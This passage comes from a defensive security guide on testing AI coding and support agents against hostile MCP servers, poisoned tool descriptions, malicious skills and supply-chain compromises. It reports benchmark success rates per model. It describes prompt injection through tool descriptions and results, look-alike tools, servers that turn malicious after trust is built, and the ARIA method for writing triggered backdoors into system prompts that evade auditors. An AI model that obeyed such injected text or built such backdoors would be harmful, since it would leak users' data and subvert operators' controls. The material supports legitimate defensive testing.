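| Malicious code | The server program tries to read a marked file and contact an outside address | Either attempt succeeds |

The last test examines the isolation around the server rather than the agent. The shop can run it only for servers on its own machines, because a remote server's code runs on the supplier's machines. *MalSkillBench* (2026) does something similar for skills by having a real coding agent load each sample in a container, where monitoring programs record file changes and requests to the operating system.

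To test for changes after approval, the shop has to choose how long the copy behaves normally before it turns malicious. Rostamzadeh and colleagues define N as the call at which the server turns malicious, with zero meaning that it is malicious from the start. A test that ends after three lookups would not reveal how the agent responds to a server that turns malicious on the tenth. The shop could compare a low N with a high one to see whether a record of good behaviour makes the agent less careful.

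### Results for hostile MCP servers

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) was the first large test of tool poisoning, an attack that the security firm Invariant Labs had named. It used 1,348 cases built from 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. Each case combined an ordinary request with an extra tool whose description was poisoned. An attack succeeded only if the agent used one of the legitimate tools for the harmful action, for example by reading a private key with the server's own file reader.

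The attacks worked 36.5% of the time on average across 20 model settings, and 72.8% of the time on o1-mini. Agents rarely refused, and even the highest refusal rate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, was under 3%. These models are now obsolete, but two of the findings still matter for writing tests.

Poisoned descriptions worked most often (46.7%) when they changed a detail of something the user had requested, such as the recipient of an e-mail. They worked less often (26.7%) when they added a separate action to a related request. A test that checks only which tools the agent called would miss the changed recipient, so tests also have to compare the arguments.

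Wang and colleagues also put attacks from InjecAgent, which were written for tool results, into tool descriptions. On Qwen3-8B, these worked at most 0.1% of the time, while the purpose-built descriptions worked 14.0% or 41.8% of the time, depending on whether the model's reasoning mode was on. The InjecAgent attacks contained only a command, while the purpose-built ones also specified when to act and gave a plausible reason. If the shop pasted its delivery-note attack into a tool description and the attack failed, the test might therefore show only that the attack was badly written.

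Liu and colleagues tested poisoned tool descriptions on eight models, all now old. The attacks worked 95.2% of the time when the description belonged to an existing, trusted tool and 82.8% when it belonged to a new one. They attribute the gap to trust, but the two groups of attacks were also worded differently, which may explain part of it. Every model completed at least 91% of the users' requests on average, so users would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

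Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *COPEX*, provide results for newer models. They changed only the model, keeping the agent program, tools and scenarios the same. They tried 25 attack types on nine models, with five scenarios per attack and three runs of each. The attacks succeeded 64.4% of the time overall, but this includes attacks that no model could have stopped, such as one that redirects network traffic and worked every time. The table shows results for the attacks closest to the mechanisms above, on the five newest leading models in the study.

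| Attack | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description demands an unnecessary call first | 40% | 60% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Description alters the user's inputs | 0% | 20% | 67% | 100% | 93% |
| Hostile content in a result | 20% | 20% | 47% | 100% | 100% |
| Look-alike server | 100% | 100% | 100% | 73% | 100% |
| Look-alike tool | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
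| Tool changes after gaining trust | 0% | 0% | 53% | 80% | 87% |

The two zeros in the last row were calculated from the published averages because the detailed results omit them. Each percentage comes from only 15 runs. A language model judged the trials for 15 of the 25 attack types, and a second model that rescored those trials agreed with it 84.2% of the time.

The Claude models were much more resistant to several of these attacks, but they still often made the unnecessary call. In a smaller experiment on four models, a guard model that screened every tool description and result did not reduce this attack's success rate. This may be because legitimate tools also include instructions to call another tool first.

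The identical results for look-alike tools suggest that three of the five scenarios always worked and two never did, whichever model ran the agent. A model has little basis for choosing between two plausible names. The shop's application should therefore control which servers and tools the agent can reach, instead of relying on the model to spot a look-alike.

These tests are cheap. Running all 375 trials on one of the commercial models cost between $2.77 and $21.53, or less than six cents per trial.

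Attacks by servers that behave well at first also often succeed. Rostamzadeh and colleagues report an average success rate of 69.5% across their nine variants. The rate fell to 42.7% with a monitor that learned each server's normal behaviour during the honest phase and looked for departures from it.

### Hostile descriptions compared with hostile results

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) provide the best comparison in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*. They used the same six harmful tasks in descriptions and in results. One task was to shut down a particular program on the computer. They ran real tools and inspected the environment afterwards to decide whether an attack had worked. The averages in the table cover all ten models they tested.

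| Model | Instruction in a description | Result that imitates the user | Result that imitates an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3% | 92% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18% | 66% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67% | 47% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52% | 8% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Average | 20% | 46% | 39% |

On average, hostile tool results worked about twice as often as hostile tool descriptions, but GPT-5 almost always resisted the results and followed the descriptions about half the time. A team that tested GPT-5 only with hostile results would have considered it nearly immune. The difference is possibly because GPT-5 was trained to treat tool results as untrusted, whereas descriptions arrive alongside the developer's own instructions.

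The averages probably understate the danger of tool descriptions. Zhang and colleagues added a bare command to each description but gave the hostile results a pretext, and *MCPTox* suggests that bare commands in descriptions are weak. In *COPEX*, GPT-5.5 was also more vulnerable to both kinds of hostile description than to hostile results, although those attacks had different goals. The shop needs to test both descriptions and results, with attacks written for each.

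Another attack in the benchmark worked more often than any of these. The hostile tool listed an unnecessary input, such as the name of the model running the agent, and the agents supplied it 76.5% of the time. GPT-5 supplied it 98.8% of the time. This is a good reason to search for the marker in calls to the tracking server itself, as well as in outgoing e-mails. Agents may be more careful with payment details, though, since a model's name is hardly a secret.

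### Hostile skills

Schmotz and colleagues hid harmful instructions in 23 otherwise legitimate skills and built 202 test cases for the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Some instructions were plainly destructive, such as one to encrypt the user's files and send away the password. The destructive instructions worked in 8.5% of runs with Claude Haiku 4.5, 15.9% with Claude Opus 4.5 and 68.3% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Newer versions have replaced these models.

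Whether the other instructions were legitimate or harmful depended on the policy. Across three models, the agents carried them out in 46.8% of runs when the system prompt contained no policy, 26.1% when it prohibited the action and 43.1% when it authorised the action. Prohibiting the action lowered the rate, but the agents still broke an explicit rule in about a quarter of runs and failed to do authorised work in more than half.

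An instruction's position in the file made a large difference to whether it worked, while changing the user's task made little. With GPT-5.2, harmful instructions worked in 18.3% of single runs, but 38.9% of instructions worked in at least one of five positions. The figures come from different sets of instructions and different judges, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The shop would still do better to test a hostile line in several places in the file than to write five versions of the customer's question.

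Attacks succeeded more often when the harmful step was hidden in a bundled script than when it was written in the skill's text (71.8% against 53.8% for policy-dependent instructions). In many cases, the agent ran the script without reading it. A test suite for skills therefore needs both hostile scripts and hostile text.

### Instructions that wait for a trigger

An attacker can program a hostile tool to stay dormant until a trigger occurs, such as a date or a certain kind of order. The server's code can check for the trigger, as in the attacks by Rostamzadeh and colleagues. Alternatively, the attacker can write the condition into text the agent reads and rely on the model to detect when it is met.

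*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) tests planted instructions that take effect in a later session. It compares several kinds of trigger, with 50 cases for each, while keeping the user's task and the planted instruction the same. Attacks triggered by a particular tool call worked 12.0% of the time on both Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3.5-Flash. Attacks triggered by a time cue worked 88.0% of the time on Plus and 82.0% on Flash, and those that required two cues together worked 78.0% and 72.0% of the time, respectively. A team that tested only tool-call triggers would have badly underestimated the risk.

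Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*, automated the writing of such hidden instructions, or backdoors. They studied coding assistants that people build by adding a system prompt to a general model and then share. A backdoor might make an assistant that looks for security flaws report "safe" whenever the code contains an unusual punctuation mark.

The ARIA system uses GPT-4o to write a backdoored prompt and its trigger. The target model then reviews the prompt as a security auditor and performs the task, first without the trigger and then with it. GPT-4o gets the results and tries again, for up to 20 rounds, if the auditor notices the backdoor, if normal performance drops, or if the trigger works less than 80% of the time.

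Chen and colleagues tested ARIA on Mistral Large 3, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the trigger present, the backdoors worked 92.7% of the time on average in flaw detection, 94.5% in writing code comments, and 88.7% and 57.5% in two code-writing tasks. In most settings, the assistants never produced the attacker's output without the trigger, and the highest rate in any setting was 25.9%. The backdoored assistants also did their normal work about as well as assistants with clean prompts, so the shop would not have found the backdoors through ordinary quality tests.

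Chen and colleagues experimented with system prompts and did not test MCP tools. Their method might also apply to MCP tools, because applications put tool descriptions in the same part of the model's context as system prompts.

### Why tests miss triggers, and what a search can find

Tests can detect a dormant instruction only if at least one of them contains the trigger. If one request in 10,000 contains the trigger, a random sample of 299 requests, enough to bound an ordinary attack's success rate below 1%, would include it only about 3% of the time. If the trigger is a date next month, no test run today will contain it.

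The shop can search for likely triggers by varying the date, the order's value, the customer's country and the number of earlier lookups. But 20 possible cues make 190 pairs, and running each pair 15 times takes 2,850 runs, or $285 at ten cents each. This search would find a trigger that depends on one or two of the listed cues, but not one that depends on a single customer's order number.

Reading the text for hidden conditions takes fewer resources and works on crude backdoors. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to audit prompts from an earlier attack that spelled out the trigger and the desired response, it flagged all of them and no clean prompts. Auditors missed ARIA's prompts 60% to 100% of the time, though ARIA had tested them against such an audit while writing them. Two more elaborate inspection methods using GPT-5.4 still missed 40% to 80%. The study measured whether an auditor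 noticed a backdoor, not whether it correctly identified the trigger, so the shop might still have to search for the trigger after detecting a backdoor.

None of this reading helps if the condition is in the code of a remote server, which the shop cannot see.

### What a pass says about the real server

The real tracking server does not run in any test that uses the hostile copy, so a pass shows that the agent withstood the misbehaviour the shop simulated, but not whether the real server misbehaves.

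Testing with the real server would provide some evidence, but a malicious server might hide its harmful behaviour during the test. *Evasive Intelligence* (2026) describes how malware has long done this when it detects signs of analysis. A tracking server could do the same if it recognised the shop's invented customers or the runner's network address.

A failed test shows that anyone who gained control of the tracking server could misuse the agent's other tools, so the shop should fix the agent even if it trusts the supplier completely. The failure is not evidence against the supplier. To judge the server itself, the shop has to examine its code, where available, and watch for changes in what the server sends.

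## Surveys of tool and skill marketplaces

Researchers have surveyed tens of thousands of MCP servers and skills that anyone can install. Published estimates of how many are dangerous range from 0.16% to 70%, largely because the surveys count different things.

### Legitimate tools that combine into an attack

In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) looked for tools that an attacker could exploit without having written them. The attack uses indirect prompt injection to get the agent to collect private data and send it away. This requires all three capabilities in the lethal trifecta (taking in outside content, reading private data and sending data out), so the researchers looked for tools with at least one of them.

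The researchers collected 1,360 MCP servers that offered 12,230 tools. They used a language model to classify the tools by their descriptions and had people check the results, which left 5,666 tools that seemed to have at least one of the capabilities. They then had an agent use these tools and confirmed that 1,062, from 370 servers (27.2% of the total), worked as the attack requires. The true share of servers may be higher, because about 30% needed outside accounts that were hard to get.

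The 370 servers may be harmless and well made, since a file reader has to read files. Only two servers had all three capabilities, so a marketplace that checks servers one at a time would find very few complete attack chains. However, an agent can connect to several servers, and the shop's agent has all three through separate tools. A reviewer who checks each tool separately could correctly find nothing wrong and still approve an agent that can leak order histories.

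Zhao and colleagues built ten such chains from popular tools and tried each one ten times, with the agent set to act without asking for approval. Nine chains leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The chain that never worked combined a web scraper, a work planner and a tool for naming music collections, which the agent had little reason to use together. In a further test of one chain, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never leaked data, while DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked it in most runs. That test used only three fixed attack texts, so an adaptive attacker might have done better against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

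### What the headline figures count

A survey could list the tracking server under four headings. The server has a *risky capability* if it passes on text from strangers, such as delivery notes. It has *vulnerable code* if a specially written parcel number can run a command on the shop's computer. A scanner might report *suspected malice* because the server reads a secret key and contacts an outside address. *Confirmed malice* requires someone to examine what the server does and rule out an innocent explanation.

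*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applied several definitions to the same 6,309 skills. A language model read every file and found at least one sensitive capability, such as running shell commands, in 4,431 skills. Only 338 skills scored high enough for malicious intent to get a "suspicious" or "malicious" verdict. About a third of the skills with any sign of malice were attack tools published as skills, which a security team might install on purpose. Some of the researchers work for the company that built the scanner, and people had not finished reviewing the flagged skills. The researchers did read 140 skills with clean verdicts in full and found no missed threats.

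Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, did much more to confirm that skills were malicious. They used pattern matching and a language model to pick 4,287 candidates from 98,380 skills. They ran these in isolated containers with fake credentials, and 762 behaved suspiciously. Two people independently reviewed all 762 and confirmed that 157 were malicious. A single attacker had published more than half of these. The registries later removed all 157.

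The figure of 157 is a lower bound. When Liu and colleagues reviewed 413 of the unconfirmed candidates, 1.9% were attacks they had missed. Another 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired during the one-minute test.

*Same Name, Different Server* is especially useful on vulnerable code because it includes hand-checked labels. A program searched the source code of 14,353 servers from the official MCP registry for 31 patterns, and one person checked 294 of its findings. Of the findings checked, 93% of those about unpinned dependencies were real, but only 17% of those about command injection, a flaw that lets an outsider's input run as a command. Correcting for these errors reduced the estimated share of servers with a serious weakness from 11.1% to about 7.6%, mostly servers left open to the network without authentication. The program found no tool poisoning, though it could detect only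 openly worded instructions. The shop is probably more likely to install a carelessly written tracking server than a poisoned one.

| What was counted | Source | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky capability: at least one | Pandey and colleagues | 4,431 of 6,309 skills | 70.2% |
| Risky capability: a tool usable in an attack chain | Zhao and colleagues | 370 of 1,360 servers | 27.2% |
| Risky capability: private data, outside content and a way to send data out | Pandey and colleagues | 628 of 6,309 skills | 10.0% |
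| Vulnerable code: serious findings before correction | *Same Name, Different Server* | 1,599 of 14,353 servers | 11.1% |
| Vulnerable code: the same findings after correction | *Same Name, Different Server* | Estimate | About 7.6% |
| Suspected malice: scanner verdict | Pandey and colleagues | 338 of 6,309 skills | 5.4% |
| Suspected malice: candidates from the first scan | Liu and colleagues | 4,287 of 98,380 skills | 4.4% |
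| Confirmed malice | Liu and colleagues | 157 of 98,380 skills | 0.16% |

The samples differ, so only rows from the same study are directly comparable.

Headlines often confuse vulnerable skills with malicious ones. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) examined 31,132 skills and found that 26.1% had a vulnerability, a figure that later papers quote. Liu and colleagues point out that this figure counts risky patterns and cannot separate malice from developers' mistakes. The sample also excludes 7,353 skills whose repositories had been deleted, and malicious skills are more likely than others to have been removed.

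Microsoft reports 336 malicious plug-ins in the marketplace of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, including credential stealers disguised as trading bots. It does not explain how anyone confirmed that they were malicious. Microsoft also reports 99 CVEs published in 2025 for MCP-related software. A CVE is an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, and a product can have many without being malicious.

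CVE counts for MCP depend heavily on how search results are filtered. For *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, He, Patel and Wang (2026) searched the CVE catalogue for MCP entries from January 2025 to February 2026 and found 119 records. They removed 11 that were duplicates or invalid, and 72 that did not clearly refer to the protocol, since "MCP" has other meanings in fields such as chip packaging. They also removed 12 that were incomplete, unconfirmed or only loosely related, which left 24. Three of those were critical flaws in a server published by Anthropic.

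*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera et al., 2026) reports that the security firm Koi Research audited 2,857 skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. *Technical Report* (2026), another study of ClawHub, confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand. That count includes skills republished under new names, so it is not the number of distinct attacks.

### Why scanners disagree

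Koc and colleagues compared the results of three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills. They work for the OpenClaw Foundation, which is responsible for the marketplace, and NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners.

VirusTotal submits the files to about 70 antivirus engines and to services that track the reputation of web addresses. It recognises known malware well but does not assess whether a written instruction gives an agent too much authority. The static analysis program searches text and code for risky patterns, such as an exposed password, but does not take the skill's purpose into account. NVIDIA's SkillSpector combines fixed rules with a language model to assess a skill's instructions and declared capabilities, but it may miss harmful code in the bundled files.

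Suppose the delivery-data company offered its tracking service as a skill. VirusTotal might detect a known password stealer among the files. Static analysis might catch a script that builds a shell command from a parcel number. SkillSpector might flag an instruction to read the customer's whole record before each lookup. If the skill had only one of these problems, the other two scanners could reasonably pass it.

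ClawHub gives each skill a verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. The table shows how often each scanner flagged skills overall and in the suspicious and malicious groups.

| Scanner | All 67,453 skills | 25,504 "suspicious" skills | 206 "malicious" skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 7.7% | 12.7% | 72.8% |
| Static analysis | 6.6% | 12.0% | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector | 48.7% | 75.3% | 6.8% |

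In total, 35,600 skills were flagged by at least one of the three scanners, but 81.9% of these were flagged by only one. All three scanners flagged the same 468 skills, or 0.69% of all skills in the dataset. For any two scanners, the skills that both flagged made up at most 10.4% of the skills that either flagged. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was between 0.045 and 0.082.

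Some of this low overlap was inevitable, because SkillSpector flagged over six times as many skills as either of the others. Even if it had flagged every skill that VirusTotal did, their overlap would have been only 16%. Comparing VirusTotal with static analysis is more telling, because they flagged similar numbers of skills (5,225 and 4,434) but had only 586 in common.

The verdicts are less reliable than the overlap figures because a language model, GPT-5.5, made nearly all of them with access to the scanners' results. VirusTotal's rate on "malicious" skills may be high partly because the model relied on VirusTotal's results.

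SkillSpector's warnings often reflect what a skill can access rather than malicious behavior. It gave its maximum risk score to a skill that copies a user's meeting notes to local files, while ClawHub judged the same skill clean. The score was reasonable because the skill uses the user's login token, but the skill did what it claimed to do.

*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports similar disagreement among scanners on another marketplace. It compared five scanners on 27,111 skills. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, and all five flagged only 33.

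The researchers then took 2,887 skills that two scanners had both flagged and had a language model compare each one with the rest of its repository, which cost about one cent per skill. Only 15 still looked suspicious. Two people checked 18 of the flagged repositories and judged all of them benign. However, the sample excluded ClawHub, where other researchers had found many malicious skills, and a careful attacker could build a convincing repository around a malicious skill.

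### Scanning when a dependency is added

The shop can run a scan whenever a pull request adds or updates an MCP server, skill or plug-in. Wang and colleagues, in their survey of MCP defences, describe MCP-Scan, an open-source scanner that suits a pipeline because it runs from the command line and writes structured results. For the tracking server, the job might work like this:

1. It reads the change to the agent's server list and identifies the exact version of the tracking server.
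2. It downloads the server's code, if the supplier provides it.
3. It asks the server for its list of tools. A local server has to be running to answer, so the job starts it in an isolated container without credentials. For a remote server, the job connects from a test account.
4. It scans the code and the tool descriptions.
5. A script compares the findings with the shop's earlier decisions, then passes the pull request, blocks it or asks a person to review it.

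The script should also treat an incomplete scan as a failure. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) found that two scanners missed a malicious skill because one of its files exceeded their size limits. If the script checks only for findings, a skipped file looks the same as a clean one.

Whether a finding should block a change depends on how often findings of that type are correct. *Same Name, Different Server* suggests that a pipeline can block on unpinned dependencies and on servers that pass a caller's credential to another service. Of the credential-passing findings, 79% were correct. Five out of six command injection findings were wrong, so these need further automated analysis before anyone reviews them.

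False alarms can be very common. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested Cisco's Skill Scanner on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills. The scanner caught 91% of the malicious skills but also flagged 33 of the benign ones. With its language-model analyser turned on, it caught 85% and flagged 40 benign skills. In *SkillGate* (2026), two other scanners wrongly flagged 50.4% and 17.4% of 1,500 benign skills.

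Scanners that raise few false alarms can also miss almost all malicious skills. In *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), Cisco's scanner, in a local configuration, flagged only 1.1% of benign skills but caught just 2.5% of malicious ones. SkillSpector's static mode caught none. The same scanner can therefore flag too many benign skills in one study and miss most malicious ones in another, depending on its settings and the test set. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) reports that its own new scanner caught 95% of malicious skills and flagged 7% of benign ones on one benchmark, but developers usually get their best results on their own tests. Benchmarks also contain mistakes. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* found six supposedly malicious skills with no identifiable harmful content.

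The tracking server would probably set off one of these false alarms. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which describes a library of skills for researchers, reports that a common cause is a skill reading its own access key to call its own service, which matches the pattern for credential theft. The tracking server must do the same each time it looks up a parcel. The shop can record the delivery company's address as the key's expected destination, so that sending the key anywhere else still raises an alarm.

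How much work false alarms create depends on how many components are scanned. Suppose a scanner catches 91% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 55% of benign ones, as Cisco's did in the first test. If ClawHub's 206 "malicious" verdicts were all correct, scanning the whole marketplace would produce about 187 real alarms and 37,000 false ones, far too many false alarms to block skills automatically. A shop that adds 12 benign components a year would get six or seven false alarms, which a programmer could investigate in a few hours. The shop should save each decision so that a minor update doesn't raise the same alarm again. Otherwise, people may start approving alarms without reading them.

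The pipeline should also check the agent's tools as a set, which a marketplace cannot do because it has no record of what else the shop has installed. The shop could record in a file which of Zhao and colleagues' three capabilities each tool has. When the pull request adds the tracking server, the script would report that the agent now has all three. A language model can draft the labels from the tool descriptions. In the study, it found 98.0% of the capabilities that human reviewers identified, and 85.5% of its labels were correct. The shop can still accept the tracking server after this warning, but it might limit the e-mail tool to the customer's own address.

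### How a scan differs from an adversarial test

Scanning the tracking server without the shop's agent reveals different problems from the adversarial tests in earlier sections, which examine the agent with a simulated attack.

| Problem | Scan of the tracking server | Adversarial test of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile instruction in a tool description | May find it | Shows whether the agent would follow a similar one |
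| Flaw in the code of a local server | May find it | Unlikely to find it |
| Remote server that secretly copies order data | Cannot inspect the code | Cannot detect it |
| Hostile delivery note from a seller | Finds nothing, because the server is honest | Shows whether the agent obeys it |
| Risky combination with the e-mail tool | Misses it unless the scan covers all the agent's tools | Shows whether a particular attack can exploit it |

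Some scanners do run the component, but this doesn't test the shop's agent. Pandey and colleagues had their own agent try almost every skill in a sandbox. 336 skills looked malicious either from reading the files or from running the skills, but only 11 looked malicious by both methods. A single run covers few of the things a skill can do. About half of the skills could run shell commands, but the researchers saw only about one in twelve do so.

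A scan that uses fixed patterns gives the same result each time, so one run is enough. Results from scanners that use language models can vary between runs. When Pandey and colleagues rescanned 89 skills, the verdict matched the first one only 84% of the time. The shop should save the full findings as well as the verdict, so that a reviewer can tell whether a new alarm comes from a change in the server or from the scanner.

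A scan result can also go out of date quickly. *Exposed by Design* (2026) counted live MCP servers on the internet several times in July 2026, and 193 of the 464 servers in one count were missing from the next, three days later. Other servers stay online but change after passing a scan.

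## Reported compromises of tools and plug-ins, and the controls they call for

In June 2026 a security firm used one of its own agent skills to show how a tool can change after passing a scan. Researchers later reported that four coding agents did not check whether the plug-ins they installed matched the approved versions. In October attackers replaced a popular editor extension with a harmful copy.

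### A skill that changed after its scans

The firm, AIR, wrote a skill for building a brand's web page with a Google design tool. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR made the skill look trustworthy by submitting it to a GitHub collection with about 36,000 stars. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, and anyone who looked up the skill then saw the whole collection's stars. AIR also advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

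The skill's files contained nothing harmful. They sent the agent to a web page for instructions on setting up the design tool, and AIR controlled the page's address. At first the address led to Google's real documentation. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those that the marketplace skills.sh uses, found nothing wrong with the files. Once people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's e-mail address, but an attacker's script could have done anything the agent had permission to do.

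*Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) traced the pull request, the review and the file on GitHub, where the file was still available in late September. Hoppe points out that an honest developer could have written every instruction in the file. A skill for a new tool might well tell the agent to consult the latest documentation, install whatever is missing and avoid bothering the user with the details. Only the address was wrong, and a reviewer would have noticed only by knowing where Google hosts the real tool.

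Security specialists have long warned people against running scripts straight from the internet. Monperrus (2026) observes in *Practical Agentic Software Supply Chain Security* that coding agents run commands and install software without a person approving each step, so the warning now applies to them too.

AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Nobody has independently confirmed this number, and AIR published it while promoting its own skill marketplace. The evidence for the method is stronger. Three weeks earlier, another security firm, Trail of Bits, had bypassed ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh. The Hacker News also reports that real attackers had been keeping harmful content on outside pages for months.

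If the shop had installed a similar skill for its support agent, a test that used a saved copy of the outside page would have kept passing after the real page changed. A nightly test with access to the real page might have caught the download, unless the attacker showed the harmful version only to certain visitors. A better test would fail whenever the agent contacts an unapproved address. It would have failed on the first day, while the page was still harmless, giving a programmer a reason to check who owned the address.

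The shop can also copy the documentation into the skill's folder and remove the link. Reviewers then see everything the agent will read, and any later edit goes through a pull request. The copy will go out of date, which is a nuisance for a new tool that changes every week.

### Plugin4Shell and the pins that agents did not verify

Pinning is the standard defence against changes to a plug-in after approval. A marketplace can pin each plug-in to one commit, a saved version of its code. Git, the version control program most developers use, identifies a commit by a 40-character hash calculated from its contents. Different code produces a different hash, so the approved hash should always lead to the approved code.

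AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, reported that Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested a plug-in's pinned commit without checking that they had received it. Anyone who controlled the plug-in's repository could give different code a name identical to the approved hash. Git would then supply the attacker's code, and the agent would report that it had installed the pinned version. Gemini CLI had a slightly different naming weakness with the same effect.

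The attack could work even if the marketplace had reviewed and pinned the plug-in correctly, because the mistake was in the agent. However, the attacker needed control of the plug-in's repository. According to Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), the attacker could be a dishonest author, someone who had stolen a maintainer's account, or a new owner. AIR says its own earlier research found 925 skills exposed to hijacking through their repositories, with 134,000 agents affected.

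Many of the millions of affected agents in AIR's headline may have been hard to attack. AIR notes that a marketplace can block the main version of the attack by accepting plug-ins only from hosts that reject names that look like hashes, which in practice means GitHub. A team that got all its plug-ins from GitHub was therefore probably safe from that version, unless it used Gemini CLI.

Digital Matters compared AIR's account of the fixes with the vendors' public pages on 27 September:

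| Agent | Fixed version | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179, released 16 June | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR, but its release notes do not mention it |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | OpenAI's list of changes mentions the new check |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | No matching entry in the list of changes |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google is retiring the program for most users |

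Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, also reported that Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had not released a fix by 21 September. The flaw had no CVE number as of 18 September, and none of the four vendors had published an advisory. A pipeline job that compares installed software with the CVE catalogue would therefore have missed it. A team that updates only when the release notes mention security could have kept using a vulnerable version of Claude Code for three months after the fix, until AIR published its findings.

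The shop's adversarial tests would have helped little, because there is nothing harmful to find before an attacker swaps the code, and afterwards the agent still reports the approved version. But the flaw does not depend on a language model's decisions, so a single ordinary test can expose it. The shop could create a harmless plug-in with the same naming conflict in a test repository, install it, and check which version was installed. It would need to repeat the test only when it updates the agent.

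Constantin describes the fix as one line of code that compares the downloaded commit with the pin and stops if they differ. Teams whose agent has no fix can run the same comparison in a separate script before the agent loads the plug-in. The script has to inspect the downloaded code rather than the agent's record, which would show the correct pin even if the code differed.

### The altered Claude Code extension

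Cursor makes a code editor with built-in agents and runs a marketplace of extensions for it. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the marketplace supplied a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about 11 hours on 29 October 2026, affecting at most 5,000 users. The copy collected details about each computer, such as the user's name and internet address, and tried to set up a lasting remote connection for the attacker.

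The remote connection failed on most computers because the attacker's code contained errors and the extension lacked the administrator rights it needed. The extension still sent the details to the attacker and installed scripts that could keep running after the user removed it. Cursor took the extension down, shut and rebuilt the marketplace, and worked with a hosting company to disconnect the attacker's server. Cursor found no evidence that anyone had tampered with other extensions or with Anthropic's official distribution.

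The attacker impersonated the extension by using its real name, rather than a look-alike, and a plausible version number. The copy also came from the place where users expected to find the extension. OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026), an outside analysis of the code, found that only one file differed from the genuine extension. The attacker had inserted 66 lines ahead of the normal code, which then ran as usual.

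OpenSourceMalware initially reported that the harmful version came from Open VSX, a separate public registry, and said that someone might have broken into an Anthropic employee's account. Cursor's investigation instead found that the attacker had used a stolen credential to put the copies directly on the cache that supplied Cursor's marketplace, according to a company statement quoted in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026). A check of Anthropic's account would therefore have shown nothing wrong.

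Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* (13 November) traces the attack to an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks AI, an outside company it used to train and run models (CyberSec24, *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users*, 2026). The key gave access to stored records of coding agents' work, mostly from 2025, and some records still contained credentials. The attackers used those credentials to get into more of Cursor's systems. Outside analysts could examine the extension, but the account of the break-in comes from Cursor alone.

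Tests in the shop's pipeline would probably have missed this attack, because programmers install editor extensions on their own computers without opening a pull request. Even if a runner had installed the extension, Claude Code would have answered normally and passed tests of its replies. To detect the attack, the shop would have had to monitor the extension's file changes and network connections.

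### The test tool is a dependency too

The test tool that attacks the shop's agent can read the agent's code, its system prompt, the saved attacks that work against it, and the model key on the runner. An attacker who controlled the tool could steal all of these. They could also make the tool always return an exit code of zero, so that every build passed.

A pipeline may download the newest version of its test tool on every run, as in Promptfoo's sample configurations. Red Hat (2026) warns about the same practice with GitHub actions. If a workflow refers to an action's main branch, each run executes whatever code is on that branch, often with access to cloud credentials or permission to change the repository. One harmful update could therefore reach many pipelines before anyone reviews it.

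If only the test tool is pinned, the libraries it installs can still change, and they run with the same access as the tool. A lock file pins both the tool and its libraries by listing the exact version and hash of every package. When a new version comes out, a programmer can update the lock file in a pull request and first run the new version against a dummy agent, in a job without credentials.

The test job does not need permission to publish releases or change code. Like an agent on a runner, it should have its own model key with a low spending cap, and it should not share a cache with any job that publishes software.

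To detect a falsified verdict, the shop can also test a small stand-in agent that always makes the forbidden refund. The pipeline should continue only if the tool reports that the attack on the stand-in succeeded. This would catch a tool that passes everything because of an attacker or a bug. It would miss a tool that reports correctly on the stand-in but falsely on the real agent, so a separate program should check the real refund log.

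Test transcripts also need protection. They can contain the system prompt, tool results and any credential the agent read, and Cursor's attackers got in through records of this kind. The shop can use dummy credentials in its tests, remove anything that looks like a key before saving the results, and delete old transcripts on a schedule. It should also replace credentials regularly, so that a key left in an old log no longer works.

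### Pinning and delayed updates

The table compares four controls on the three cases above, and on the shop's tracking server if its supplier turned hostile.

| Case | Verified pin | Publisher's signature | Approved network addresses only | One-day wait before updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
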